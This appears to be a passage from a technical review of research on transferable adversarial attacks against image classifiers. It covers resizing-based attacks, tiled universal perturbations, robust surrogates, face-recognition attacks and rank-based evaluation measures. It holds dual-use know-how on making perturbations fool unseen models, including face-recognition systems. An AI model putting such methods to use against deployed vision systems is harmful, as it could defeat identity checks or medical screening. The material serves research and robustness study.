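Peng and colleagues propose a version that fills the gap, the self-universal hypothesis. The name comes from universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns that fool a classifier on most images. A self-universal perturbation instead fools the classifier on many transformed copies of one image.

They reason that because each training picture usually has a single label, a network learns to rely on one dominant object and largely ignores the rest. Suppose a picture shows a vase on a table. At the original size, the surrogate responds mostly to the vase, so an attack only has to overcome the vase. A victim that gives more weight to the table may then fail to give the target label. When the attacker enlarges or shrinks the picture, the surrogate may respond to the table too, and the attack then has to turn both objects towards the target label.

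Peng and colleagues support the idea by comparing two kinds of targeted attack. One trains a generator network to produce perturbations for a single target label, which takes many training images. The other computes a perturbation for one image and needs no further data. The generator's perturbations hardly transfer if it trains on too few images, and those from the single-image attack hardly transfer without input transformations. Success rises as the generator trains on more images and as the single-image attack uses a wider range of sizes. Peng and colleagues conclude that resized copies of one picture can have much the same effect as a large collection of different pictures.

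Plain resizing takes much less computation than training a generator. In a later test by Liu and colleagues, a generator called M3D needed 50,000 images and ten hours of training to reach a targeted success rate of about 60% for the label "street sign". Plain resizing reached a similar rate in 40 minutes without any training images.

But the two success curves could rise for different reasons. More training images stop a generator from fitting the quirks of a few pictures, while more image sizes might just stop an attack from fitting the quirks of its surrogate. To support their explanation, Peng and colleagues would need to show that resizing helps more on crowded pictures than on pictures of a single object against a plain background, but they didn't divide their images this way. They relied on the index I, which ranks labels on resized attacked images, and concluded from it that using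 content at different sizes is sufficient and necessary for better targeted transfer.

Some finished attacks do use existing content. In examples from Liu and colleagues, a bird's crest came to look like church windows, and the background behind a flock of geese took on the texture of a conch shell. The second example fits the self-universal version well, because the attack changed part of the picture that has little to do with its label. However, these are selected examples, and Liu and colleagues report similar behaviour for all the attacks they compared.

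### Shared tolerance of size

Liu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier paper, put more weight on the tolerance to changes in size that networks learn from varied photographs and random resized crops. Most image networks are trained this way, so networks with very different designs share this tolerance. An attack that works at many sizes exploits it, so it is more likely to work on an unknown network.

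This explanation is almost the reverse of the self-universal one. Peng and colleagues value resizing because it changes the network's response and introduces new content, whereas the tolerance explanation depends on the response staying much the same. Liu and colleagues keep both ideas. Both could be true of different parts of an image, but evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other.

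To study how resizing affects features without using a victim, they introduced a measure called self-alignment. It compares how two networks arrange the same set of images. For each image, one finds the k images with the most similar features in one network, does the same in the other network, and counts how many appear in both groups:

$$\mathrm{Alignment}(\Phi,\Psi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^{\Phi}(i)\cap N_k^{\Psi}(i)|}{k}$$

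Here Φ and Ψ are the two sets of features, and N_k(i) is the group of k nearest neighbours of image i. Liu and colleagues used 1,000 images and 100 neighbours. If 42 of an image's 100 neighbours are the same in both networks, its score is 0.42. Two random groups of 100 would share about ten images, so the score expected by chance is about 0.10.

They computed targeted attacks on ResNet-50 without any input transformation and compared the features of the surrogate with those of several victims:

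| Comparison | Score |
|---|---|
| Surrogate and victims, clean images | 0.42 |
| Victims, clean images and attacked images | 0.32 |
| Victims and surrogate, attacked images | 0.12 |
| Surrogate, attacked images and clean images | 0.10 |

The networks arrange clean images in fairly similar ways. The attack reduces the surrogate's score to chance, presumably because the surrogate's features now reflect the 1,000 target labels instead of the images' content. The victims keep more of their original arrangement.

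Liu and colleagues therefore argue that a useful transformation should move the surrogate's features on attacked images closer to its features on clean ones. The surrogate would then respond more like the victims, and its gradients would be a better guide to them. Self-alignment is the score in the last row of the table, measured after the attacker transforms the attacked images. Among 12 basic transformations, including rotation, perspective distortion and colour changes, resizing raised self-alignment the most and over the widest range of intensities. Self-alignment also followed a similar trend to the alignment between the surrogate and real victims.

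A score of 0.32 means that about two thirds of the neighbours changed, even though the attack almost never produced the target label. A network compared with itself on unchanged images would score 1. Liu and colleagues describe 0.32 as comparable to the 0.42 between different networks and treat the victims' features as nearly unaffected by the attack, which makes this step in their argument weaker than it looks.

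A high self-alignment score also doesn't show that networks share features at particular sizes. A transformation scores well if it disrupts the perturbation and leaves the picture recognizable. Resizing can disrupt an attack by misaligning the perturbation with the network's grid, as described earlier, and a network trained on varied sizes has a general tolerance of size, so it will still recognize the picture. Together, these effects explain the high score without requiring any feature to be tied to a particular size.

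Resizing also has much in common with other geometric changes. Liu and colleagues measured the self-transferability of 12 attacks in 40 settings, which is how well each attack still worked on its surrogate after a basic transformation. Attacks that still worked well after resizing also tended to work well after rotation, shear and shifting. We would expect a weaker connection if resizing gave access to a separate set of shared features.

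There is better evidence that the shared features are broad. Liu and colleagues altered ImageNet pictures to make a ResNet-50 surrogate classify them as "Model T", an early car. They then tested the pictures on three networks trained on a different dataset to find and outline objects. These networks found a car in 8.8% to 10.2% of the original pictures and in 37.5% to 65.3% of the altered ones. The rise was smallest for the network built around a ResNet-101, the design most similar to the surrogate's, so similarity of design doesn't explain the transfer here.

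### Training with and without random resized crops

If shared size tolerance comes from training, changing the training should change transfer. Liu and colleagues compared three ResNet-50 networks. One trained with the standard random resized crop, which can cut out as little as 8% of a picture's area. A square crop of that area is 28% as wide as a square picture, and the training software enlarges it about 3.5 times. For another network, the smallest crop was 41% of the area, or 64% of the width, and the largest enlargement was about 1.6 times. The last network trained without random crops, on the resized centre of each picture. The table gives the accuracy in per cent on clean images:

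| Training | ImageNet validation images | Images used for attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard crops | 76.1 | 93.2 |
| Reduced crops | 75.2 | 90.6 |
| No random crops | 69.0 | 79.3 |

Liu and colleagues report that networks trained with weaker crops tended to be less effective surrogates for attacks with input transformations, and harder to attack as victims. They say that cropping during training improves accuracy but also makes a network more vulnerable to transferred attacks.

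Lower accuracy could account for some of this. A surrogate that recognizes objects less well has less useful information about the target label, so its attacks should transfer worse. These attacks were targeted, so a less accurate victim may also be harder to fool. A network that often fails to recognize a real street sign may fail to recognize the traces of one in a perturbation.

The network with reduced crops gives the fairer comparison because its accuracy on the validation images is only 0.9 points below the standard network's. Liu and colleagues report that transfer changed with the strength of the crops, so accuracy probably isn't the whole explanation. The results for the network without random crops are harder to interpret because its accuracy was 7.1 points lower on the validation images and 13.9 points lower on the images used for the attacks.

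Besides changing size, the crops show the network different parts of each picture in different positions, and the usual software stretches them slightly. The experiment therefore can't separate tolerance of size from tolerance of missing or displaced content. The standard network also used published weights, so it may differ from the others in other details of training. With only one network of each kind, the experiment doesn't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

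Two attacks built around resizing, the full S4ST attack and H-Aug, still transferred best from a network trained without random crops, and that network was more vulnerable to them than to other attacks. Liu and colleagues conclude that natural photographs contain enough variety in size to create the tolerance by themselves, and that random crops strengthen it. This is possible, but the averaging explanation predicts the same result, because it doesn't require training on varied sizes. Both attacks also include changes other than resizing.

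### Faces and X-rays

Face recognition allows another test because its images have standard framing. The software usually finds fixed points on a face, such as the eyes, and resizes every face to the same dimensions. The models also usually train without random resized crops. If resizing improves transfer because classifiers have learned to tolerate changes in size, it should improve transfer less between face-recognition models.

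Liu and colleagues tested it on 600 pairs of face pictures, half of which showed the same person twice. They altered one picture in each non-matching pair to make the two faces look alike to a surrogate, then tried the pairs on four other face-recognition networks. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network gives a random matching pair a higher similarity than a random non-matching pair. A perfect network scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

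| Attack | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.96 |
| No input transformation | 0.72 |
| Scale-Invariant Method (pixel intensity) | 0.62 |
| Resized variant of Diverse Inputs | 0.62 |
| Base operation of S4ST | 0.54 |

The base operation, which only changes the picture's size and position, still reduced the networks' accuracy to near chance, a larger drop than any other attack in the comparison caused. This counts against the strongest form of the tolerance explanation, that resizing works only because networks have trained on objects of very different sizes.

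The evidence is still consistent with a weaker form of this explanation. Geometric changes raised self-alignment over a narrower range of intensities on faces than on ordinary photographs, as one would expect if face networks tolerate such changes less. Liu and colleagues therefore reduced the largest enlargement from 1.7 to 1.4. Tuning this setting for faces may have given their attack an advantage over the others. On faces, the attack that varies pixel intensity also did as well as the resized variant of Diverse Inputs, although it had been far behind on ImageNet, so the advantage of resizing may be smaller for faces.

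Chest X-rays are also framed in a standard way, but they are a less useful test. Liu and colleagues attacked networks that detect an enlarged heart. An attack without an input transformation lowered the average AUC from 0.82 to 0.78. The full S4ST attack lowered it to 0.51, but its flips and colour changes may also have contributed. Some of the networks had trained on ImageNet before training on X-rays, and may have learned to tolerate changes in size then.

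### Changing the size of a perturbation's texture

All these experiments resize the picture and the perturbation together. In *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024) changed only the size of the perturbation's pattern. They worked with universal perturbations, which often contain visible textures. One that they computed on ResNet-50 looked like coral, and the network labelled the perturbation itself "coral". When they replaced the perturbation's centre with four copies of a small, particularly coral-like piece, the share of images with a changed prediction rose from 80.3% to 84.3%.

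They then built this repetition into the attack. The attacker computes a small square tile v and repeats it α times across and α times down to fill the image:

$$\delta = \mathrm{tile}(v,\alpha)$$

At each step, the attacker changes the tile and keeps every value within the budget, here 10/255. On a 224-pixel image, α = 8 gives a tile 28 pixels wide. The attack used 1,000 training images, one from each ImageNet category, and Huang and colleagues tested it on 50,000 others. The table gives the fooling ratio, which is the percentage of images for which the prediction changes, for perturbations computed on ResNet-50:

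| Tile width in pixels (α) | ResNet-50 itself | VGG19 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNet-v2 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 (1) | 80.30 | 53.03 | 41.64 | 51.50 | 17.34 |
| 112 (2) | 87.22 | 59.45 | 49.91 | 57.12 | 18.82 |
| 56 (4) | 89.92 | 63.83 | 58.12 | 63.99 | 20.99 |
| 28 (8) | 92.73 | 80.13 | 66.16 | 72.28 | 23.14 |
| 14 (16) | 78.47 | 61.28 | 51.90 | 55.93 | 16.97 |
| 7 (32) | 53.96 | 73.13 | 33.97 | 63.98 | 14.81 |

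The size of the texture matters. Transfer to VGG19 was 27 points higher with the 28-pixel tile than with the full-size perturbation, then fell by 19 points at 14 pixels. All four victims were most vulnerable at 28 pixels, as we would expect if they shared a bias toward features of that size. The transformer was affected much less than the others at every size.

Other surrogates gave different results. VGG19 was most vulnerable to 28-pixel tiles from ResNet-50, 14-pixel tiles from DenseNet-121 and 7-pixel tiles from MobileNet-v2. MobileNet-v2's perturbations worked best at 7 pixels against all three other convolutional networks. If each victim had its own vulnerable size, the best tile size for VGG19 should have been about the same from every surrogate.

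When the surrogate was a transformer, all four convolutional victims were again most vulnerable to 28-pixel tiles, even though that was far from the size that worked best on the transformer itself. Tiles of 112 pixels fooled the transformer on 76.8% of images and ResNet-50 on 35.9%, while tiles of 28 pixels fooled the transformer on 37.2% and ResNet-50 on 48.7%. These results make it less likely that the peak with ResNet-50 as surrogate is explained by the strength of the perturbation on ResNet-50 itself, where the 28-pixel tile was also the most effective. They are the study's clearest evidence that convolutional networks are most vulnerable to the same tile size, though the results with MobileNet and DenseNet as surrogates don't fit this pattern.

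Repeating a tile also reduces the number of values the attacker can set, from 150,528 for the full image to 2,352 for a 28-pixel tile. Huang and colleagues think this explains much of the improvement. A full-size perturbation often contains areas of meaningless noise, while a small tile is easier to fill with an effective texture. The attacker has too little freedom if the tile is too small.

Their tests with fewer training images support this. With ten images, the full-size perturbation changed ResNet-50's prediction on 22.0% of test images, and the 28-pixel tile on 71.7%. With 1,000 images, the figures were 80.3% and 92.7%. The tile's advantage shrank from almost 50 points to 12 with more training images, which suggests that much of it comes from preventing overfitting to those images.

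Targeted attacks can distinguish supplying features of a particular label from merely changing the prediction. Huang and colleagues tried five target labels, such as "starfish" and "pineapple", on the four convolutional networks they had used as surrogates. For all 20 combinations of label and network, the network predicted the target label most often with tiles of 112 or 56 pixels. With tiles of 14 pixels or less, the networks predicted it for fewer than 5% of images, although 7-pixel tiles still changed between 32% and 71% of predictions.

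Very fine textures therefore disrupt recognition without giving the network features of the target. This may be why the 7-pixel tile from ResNet-50 fooled VGG19 more often than it fooled ResNet-50 itself. VGG19 may be sensitive to fine repeated patterns, whether or not the two networks share features of that size. Testing random tiles would show how much of the effect comes from repetition alone.

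### Shared but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues gave another explanation for transfer, which doesn't involve image size. They argued that images contain features that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can change. Networks use these features because training rewards accuracy. Different networks learn many of the same features from the same data, so a perturbation that changes them affects other networks too.

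Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack can also work without such features. The attacker tries to give one network the target label while ten other networks keep the correct label. In symbols, the attacker minimizes

$$L(f,x,y_t)+\mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i,x,y)\big],$$

where f is the network under attack, y_t is the target label, y is the true label, and 𝔼 averages over the ten other networks f_i. All of them were small ResNets that had trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. With a budget of 8/255, this attack succeeded on 98.6% of images against f, almost as often as the standard iterative attack at 99.6%. Against a newly trained network, it produced the target label on only 0.8% of images, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack.

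In the formula g = a + b, Nakkiran's perturbation is almost entirely b, so an attacker can fool a network almost perfectly without relying on anything that other networks share. Success on the surrogate is therefore weak evidence of transfer, and it makes sense that a transformation could improve transfer by making the attack rely less on the surrogate's own quirks.

Nakkiran then tested whether the perturbations contained features that predict their target label. He trained new networks on attacked images labelled with the attack's target, so every label looked wrong to a person. If the perturbations contain real features of the target, a network trained on these images should still recognize some clean ones. A network trained on images from standard attacks labelled 23.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. A network trained on images from the attacks that don't transfer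 labelled 2.5% correctly.

In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that both kinds of adversarial example exist and argued that the result strengthens the link between transfer and predictive features. A new network trained on the perturbations that didn't transfer also learned nothing useful about clean images. The result also fit the trend in their earlier experiments, which compared how well networks learn from attacked images with how easily attacks transfer to them.

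The size hypothesis is compatible with this explanation but adds that the shared features depend on size. Nakkiran's experiment doesn't test whether they do. It used 32-pixel images without resizing them, and all the networks had the same design. It does show that shared predictive features can explain a large difference in transfer without reference to size.

### Surrogates with a little robustness

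Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, kept the attack the same and changed the surrogate. They used ResNet-50 networks that had trained on attacked images with different budgets, which here limit the square root of the sum of all squared changes. They computed targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with the usual limit of 16/255 per pixel value and 300 steps. Every attack included Diverse Inputs. The table gives the targeted success rate in per cent for the most effective loss function overall:

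| Surrogate's training budget | VGG16 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 40.0 | 77.9 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 78.8 | 84.0 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 62.4 | 67.0 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

A very small amount of adversarial training almost doubled the success rate on VGG16 and raised it more than eightfold on the vision transformer. The random resizing was the same throughout, so it can't explain these differences.

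Springer and colleagues suggest that the features a slightly robust network relies on overlap with those of every ordinary network they tested, and much more than ordinary networks' features overlap with each other. With stronger adversarial training, the surrogate relies less on the fragile features that ordinary networks still use, and its attacks transfer less well. This would explain why attacks on the two convolutional victims succeeded most when the surrogate was trained at the small budget. Attacks on the transformers worked better with a surrogate trained at the larger budget, so the right amount of robustness depends on the victim.

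They also studied attacks that try to reproduce chosen features in a network's second-to-last layer instead of a label. These features transferred substantially from slightly robust surrogates but not from ordinary ones. Ordinary networks may therefore arrange clean pictures in similar ways, as the alignment score of 0.42 suggests, and still respond quite differently to a perturbation.

Jiang and Chen's finding that random resizing weakens attacks from adversarially trained surrogates is harder to explain with the size hypothesis. If resizing lets an attack use more shared features, it should also help when the surrogate shares many features with the victim. Resizing might make no difference if a robust surrogate already responds to those features, but that wouldn't explain why the attacks became worse. The trade-off between noise and distortion predicts weaker attacks, although its detailed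 predictions were often wrong. However, Jiang and Chen measured untargeted attacks. Springer and colleagues used Diverse Inputs in every targeted attack, so their results don't show whether resizing helped or harmed those attacks.

### Coarse and fine patterns

Resizing might also improve transfer by changing the spatial frequencies in a perturbation. Low frequencies are broad patterns that change gradually, and high frequencies are fine patterns that alternate every few pixels. Resizing tends to weaken fine patterns, so an attack that must still work after resizing may rely more on broad ones. If networks respond more similarly to broad patterns than to fine ones, the attack will transfer better, even if no network has features tied to a particular size.

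Some results fit this explanation. Liu and colleagues compressed their attacked images as JPEGs, which removes fine detail first. The S4ST attack still often succeeded when the compression was strong enough to reduce the victim models' accuracy on clean images, so its perturbations can't consist mainly of fine detail.

Broader patterns alone aren't enough for transfer, though. All of Liu and colleagues' targeted attacks use a 5 × 5 filter that favours broader patterns, yet the attack with no input transformation almost never succeeded. An attack that adds random noise to the image's frequency spectrum, without resizing, had a success rate of 19.8%. That is close to Diverse Inputs at its usual settings but far below plain resizing over a wide range. Varying the frequencies may therefore provide some of the benefit, although Liu and colleagues didn't tune the frequency attack as they had tuned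 the resizing.

Huang and colleagues' results also contradict the rule that broader patterns transfer better. A repeated tile can't contain a wave longer than its own width, apart from a uniform change in brightness or colour. Using a 28-pixel tile instead of a 224-pixel one therefore removed the broadest patterns, yet transfer from ResNet-50 to every victim improved. The tile's width doesn't limit how fine the patterns can be, so the victims may have responded to texture 28 pixels wide or to much finer detail inside each tile.

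## How is a change in label ranking under resizing measured?

Peng and colleagues' index I uses enlarged and shrunken copies of an image to measure how far an attack pushes the image's top labels down the classifier's ranking. Researchers had already introduced several rank measures for attacked images at a single size, because a success rate shows only whether the prediction changed.

### Where the old label goes

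Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph "tabby cat". One attack changes the prediction to "Egyptian cat" and leaves "tabby cat" in second place. Another changes it to "snowplough" and moves "tabby cat" down to 400th place. Each attack counts as one success, although the correct label falls much further in the second case.

*FDA* (Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu, 2019) proposes two measures to separate such cases. The old label's new rank is the rank of the original prediction after the attack. The new label's old rank is the rank of the new prediction before the attack, so a large number means that the network now predicts a label to which it had given a very low probability. Both are averaged over the images whose prediction changed.

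They compared four attacks on VGG-16, all with a budget of 4/255 and five steps:

| Aim of the attack | Predictions changed (%) | Old label's new rank | New label's old rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the strongest rival above the old label | 99.9 | 29 | 6 |
| Lower confidence in the old label | 99.9 | 308 | 57 |
| Raise the least likely label | 93.8 | 218 | 540 |
| Disrupt the features in every layer | 97.8 | 455 | 433 |

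The top two attacks have the same success rate, but one leaves the original label about ten times as far down the ranking as the other. The attack that raises the least likely label changes fewer predictions than any other, but the labels it produces ranked 540th on average before the attack.

Ganeshan and colleagues designed the attack in the last row. They had found that ordinary attacks change the output while the network's inner layers keep much of the information about the clean picture, and they expected low ranks for the old label to accompany a loss of that information. They tested this on a captioning program that takes its image features from a version of Inception-v3. The program's captions scored 103.2 for clean pictures and 2.8 for pure noise on a standard measure of similarity to human captions. The attack on every layer reduced the score to 4.9.

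The other attacks fit this pattern less well. On Inception-v3, lowering confidence in the old label moved that label to rank 525 on average, while raising confidence in the least likely label moved the old one only to rank 92. Yet the caption scores were almost the same, at 48.0 and 47.1. The caption test used twice the budget of the ranking test, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the old label's rank is an unreliable guide to how much of the picture's content the network still represents.

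### Fooling rate at rank K

A few images with very large ranks can also distort the average. If the old label ranks 2nd, 2nd, 8th and 400th on four images, its average rank is 103, although it stays in the top ten on three of them.

Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, avoid this by counting images. Their fooling rate at rank K is the share of images on which the old label drops out of the top K, so at K = 1 it is the ordinary fooling rate. For the four pictures above, the rate is 100% at K = 1, 50% at K = 5 and 25% at K = 10. They intended it to measure how badly an attack damages the visual features that support the old label.

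They applied seven attacks to four convolutional networks, using 10,000 images the networks labelled correctly. DeepFool never pushed the old label below third place. It almost always swapped the top two labels, because it moves the image only just across the nearest boundary between labels. An iterative gradient attack with a budget of about 10/255 pushed the old label much further down. On ResNet-152, the area under its curve of fooling rate against K was 0.71, compared with 0.02 for DeepFool.

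### Stronger attacks and transfer

*Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) measures both untargeted and targeted attacks by the interest class rank. This is the rank, after the attack, of the true label in an untargeted attack or of the target label in a targeted one. A large number means a strong untargeted attack but a weak targeted one. For a single image, the rank shows whether the attack succeeds at any given K. For example, if the true label ranks 20th, an untargeted attack has succeeded at K = 10 but not at K = 30. An average rank over many images does not show this.

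Zhang and colleagues used the measure to question the idea that strong attacks transfer badly. In the benchmark described at the beginning, ten steps without momentum worked almost perfectly on the surrogate but transferred worse than a single large step. They attribute at least part of this to the iterative attack's smaller perturbation. A single large step takes pixel values to the limit of the budget, but values that move back and forth between steps end up short of it. In their tests, adding more steps of the same size improved transfer, and the iterative attack eventually overtook the single-step one.

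They also compared three losses in an untargeted attack on ResNet-50, with 20 steps and a budget of 16/255. The Carlini–Wagner loss compares the true label with its strongest rival. Cross-entropy, the standard loss, depends on the confidence in the true label. Their own loss, relative cross-entropy, takes the cross-entropy for the true label and subtracts the average cross-entropy over all labels. The terms that the labels share cancel, which leaves

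$$L=\bar z - z_y,$$

where z_y is the score of the true label before the softmax and z̄ is the average score of all labels. Raising this loss pushes the true label's score down relative to the others without favouring any particular rival.

Every attack succeeded on all images against the surrogate. The table gives the average rank of the true label on both networks and the success rate on the victim, DenseNet-121:

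| Loss | Rank on ResNet-50 | Success on DenseNet-121 (%) | Rank on DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 390 | 76.5 | 14.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 753 | 75.4 | 34.2 |
| Relative cross-entropy | 1,000 | 75.8 | 72.1 |

The success rates on the victim differ by about one point, but the ranks differ by a factor of almost five. When Zhang and colleagues added momentum, Diverse Inputs and gradient smoothing, all three success rates rose above 98%, and the ranks on DenseNet-121 rose to 78, 221 and 483. The losses came in the same order on the surrogate and the victim. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger attacks transfer better when success is measured by rank.

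This finding applies to untargeted attacks. In a targeted attack with the same additions, the target label's average rank on the surrogate was 1.00 with cross-entropy and 1.01 with relative cross-entropy, but the success rates on DenseNet-121 were 38.2% with cross-entropy and 70.2% with relative cross-entropy. Once the target label ranks first on nearly every image, its rank on the surrogate can't show which attack will transfer better.

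Zhang and colleagues also measured the true label's rank after changing the attacked images. With cross-entropy, the rank on ResNet-50 went from 753 to 489 after a change in brightness, 460 after a change in contrast and 71 after added noise. With relative cross-entropy, it went from 1,000 to 898, 877 and 201. The index I similarly measures changes in rank under resizing, but for many labels instead of one.

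### Comparing lists of labels

Brama, Dery and Grinshpoun (2022) also consider more than one label in *Evaluation of Neural Networks defenses and attacks using NDCG and reciprocal rank metrics*. They adapt normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a score for search engines that is high when the most relevant results are near the top of the list.

The clean image determines which labels count as relevant. Labels with a confidence of at least a chosen threshold, such as 1%, receive a relevance based on their scores before the softmax, and all others receive zero. The sum over the attacked image's ranking is

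$$\mathrm{DCG}=\sum_i \frac{2^{r_i}-1}{\log_2(1+i)},$$

where r_i is the relevance of the label now in place i. The logarithm reduces the contribution of relevant labels further down. Dividing by the same sum for the clean image gives the NDCG, which is 1 if the relevant labels keep their places and falls as they move down.

In one example, VGG19 gave a clean picture the labels "toy poodle" with 62% confidence and "miniature poodle" with 37%. No other label reached 1%. A single-step attack swapped these two labels, and the NDCG over the first 12 places was 0.995. A targeted attack put "snowmobile" first, "miniature poodle" fourth and "toy poodle" 11th, which lowered the NDCG to 0.433, although both attacks would count equally toward the success rate.

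Brama and colleagues then tested three untargeted and two targeted attacks on about 550 images each, excluding failed attacks. The untargeted attacks lowered the score mainly for the top-ranked label, and the score levelled off at around 0.7 for the labels that followed. The targeted attacks disturbed the whole upper part of the ranking.

The proposed defence reciprocal rank is a simpler score for tests where only the correct label matters. If the correct label has rank R and confidence p, the score is (1 + p)/(1 + R), or zero if the label falls outside a chosen number of top places. In the example with the swapped poodle labels, the correct label has rank 2 and confidence 0.428, so the score is (1 + 0.428)/(1 + 2), or 0.476. The "snowmobile" picture scores zero when only the top five places count.

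### Building the index I

Peng and colleagues designed their index to test the self-universal hypothesis, which attributes better transfer to attacking picture content that the network overlooks at the original size. They assume that labels supported by something in the picture tend to rank high on the clean image, and that the more an attack exploits the content behind a label, the lower that label should rank afterwards.

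The calculation has five steps:

1. Resize the clean image by a relative scale s and list the k labels that the surrogate ranks highest.
2. Resize the attacked image by the same factor and find the ranks of those k labels.
3. Average the k ranks, and then average the result over all images.
4. Repeat these steps at the relative scale 1/s and add the two averages.
5. Repeat the whole calculation for several values of s and average the sums.

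Peng and colleagues set k to 50 and used ten scales, which exclude the original size: 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0 and their reciprocals. An image 224 pixels wide grows to between 269 and 448 pixels or shrinks to between 112 and 187.

If A(s) is the average rank from the third step, then

$$A(s)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{rank}\big(f(R_s(x_{\mathrm{adv}})),\,c_i(R_s(x))\big)\Big],\qquad I=\mathbb{E}_s\big[A(s)+A(1/s)\big].$$

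Here f is the surrogate, x_adv is the attacked image, R_s resizes an image by a factor of s, and c_i is the label ranked i-th for the resized clean image. The labels are ranked separately at each size, so a label that ranks high only when the image is small counts only at small sizes. All k labels have equal weight, regardless of the surrogate's confidence in them.

### What the numbers mean

The formula adds the averages for s and 1/s, so I is twice the average rank. The following reference values for k = 50 and 1,000 labels are calculated from the formula and are not results from Peng and colleagues' paper.

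If the attack leaves all 50 labels in place at every size, their ranks are 1 to 50. The average is 25.5, so I is 51. If the attack only moves a label from outside the 50 to the top, the ranks of the 50 become 2 to 51 and I is 53. If the label moved to the top was already among the 50, its rise cancels the other labels' fall and I stays at 51. I is largest when the 50 labels fill the last 50 places, 951 to 1,000. Their average rank is then 975.5, and I is 1,951.

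A fall by a single label has little effect on I. If the top label drops to last place at every size and the other 49 each move up by one, I is only 89. If all 50 labels drop by 100 places, I is 251. If the predictions at the tested sizes are taken as the old labels, the old label's new rank would be 1,000 in the first case and 101 in the second.

A classifier with only five labels shows the calculation in full. Suppose k is 2, the relative scales are 1.5 and 1/1.5, and the target label is "sign":

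| Image | Ranking at 1.5 | Ranking at 1/1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | vase, table, bowl, lamp, sign | vase, lamp, table, bowl, sign |
| Attacked | sign, bowl, vase, lamp, table | vase, sign, lamp, table, bowl |

On the enlarged clean image, the top two labels are "vase" and "table". The attack moves them to ranks 3 and 5, an average of 4. On the shrunken image, the top two are "vase" and "lamp", which move to ranks 1 and 3, an average of 2. The index is 4 + 2 = 6. It would be 3 if no rank had changed, and its maximum is 9. The attack produces the target label on the enlarged image but not on the shrunken one, but the index combines both results in one number.

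### The original results

Peng and colleagues calculated the index for targeted attacks on a surrogate model, ResNet-50, using that model's label ranks. They plotted it against the average targeted success rate on 14 victim models, so the plot compares an attack's effect at different image sizes on one network with its transfer to others.

Peng and colleagues ran one set of attacks that used only resizing. At each step, they drew a relative scale between 1/r and r, and they repeated the attack with larger values of r. Both the index and the success rate rose as r grew. They took the rise in the index as a sign that it measures what they intended.

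The other set contained five attacks that they describe as not involving resizing:

- the Scale-Invariant Method, which changes pixel intensity
- Admix, which blends the image with pictures from other classes
- an attack that adds noise to the image's frequency spectrum
- an attack that warps the image elastically
- an attack that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image

In the paper's main comparison, the attacks' success rates ranged from 2.1% for Admix to 60.0% for the shuffled blocks. Attacks with a higher index tended to transfer better within this set too.

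Peng and colleagues fitted a separate rising curve to each set. The gap between the curves means that attacks with the same index can have different success rates, depending on whether they use resizing. They took this gap as a reason to combine resizing with other changes. When they added a random change to the whole image, such as a shift, a rotation or noise, the success rate of their basic resizing attack rose from 59.9% to 74.5%.

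Peng and colleagues use the curves to argue that resizing is both empirically sufficient and empirically necessary for targeted transfer, but they define these terms in their own way. They call resizing sufficient if the index and the success rate both rise as the range of sizes widens, which the curve for resizing attacks supports. They call it necessary if attacks unrelated to resizing also have a higher index when they transfer better, which the curve for the other five attacks supports. They acknowledge that the experiment is incomplete because they couldn't test every transformation or combination, but they consider the results persuasive because the attacks are published and widely studied.

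In the group's later paper, Liu and colleagues chose the settings of their attack by self-transferability, which follows the target label instead of the old ones. For a transformation T and a target label t, it is the average of

$$f_t(T(x_{\mathrm{adv}}))-f_t(T(x)),$$

where f_t is the surrogate's confidence in the target label.

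## What can a ranking measure show about how an attack works?

A ranking measure such as the index I can show that an attack still affects its surrogate when the image is resized. It can't show that the attack transfers because of features tied to particular sizes, since an attack that uses no such features can score just as high. Attacks that transfer well also tend to keep working after rotation, shear and shifting, so the index probably reflects a more general property than reliance on size-specific features.

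### What the index does show

Peng and colleagues compare the clean and attacked images at the same size, so resizing alone can't raise the index. Suppose resizing a clean photograph moves its original top 50 labels from an average rank of 25.5 to 60. A measure based on those labels would rise from 51 to 120 without any attack. The index instead uses the top 50 labels of the resized clean photograph, so it stays at 51.

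The range of sizes also makes the index a demanding test. Its smallest enlargement is 20%, while a zoom of 0.2% was enough to undo an attack in Athalye's demonstration. If an attack stops working when the image changes size, the old labels return to the top and the index drops back towards 51. A high index therefore shows that the attack still affects the surrogate at sizes other than the original.

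The attack may affect only enlarged images or only shrunken ones, though. The average rank of 50 labels is between 25.5 and 975.5, so an attack that affects only enlarged images could reach 975.5 + 25.5 = 1,001. Only a higher index proves some effect on both enlarged and shrunken images.

The index also takes little compute compared with the attack. For each picture, the surrogate classifies ten resized clean images and ten resized attacked ones, while the attack takes 900 gradient steps. Calculating the index requires no access to a victim.

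### Why rising together isn't enough

The index and the targeted success rate rose together. Peng and colleagues argue more broadly from this that using picture content at different sizes is sufficient and necessary, in their own sense of those words, for better transfer.

For the attacks that use resizing, widening the range of sizes improved transfer, which is good evidence that resizing helps. The index was supposed to explain why, but it adds little here because it tests the attack at sizes that the attacker may already have included. An attack that draws relative scales between 1/1.2 and 1.2 covers two of the ten sizes in the index, and one that draws them between 1/2 and 2 covers all ten. We would therefore expect the index to rise as the range widens, whatever makes the attack transfer.

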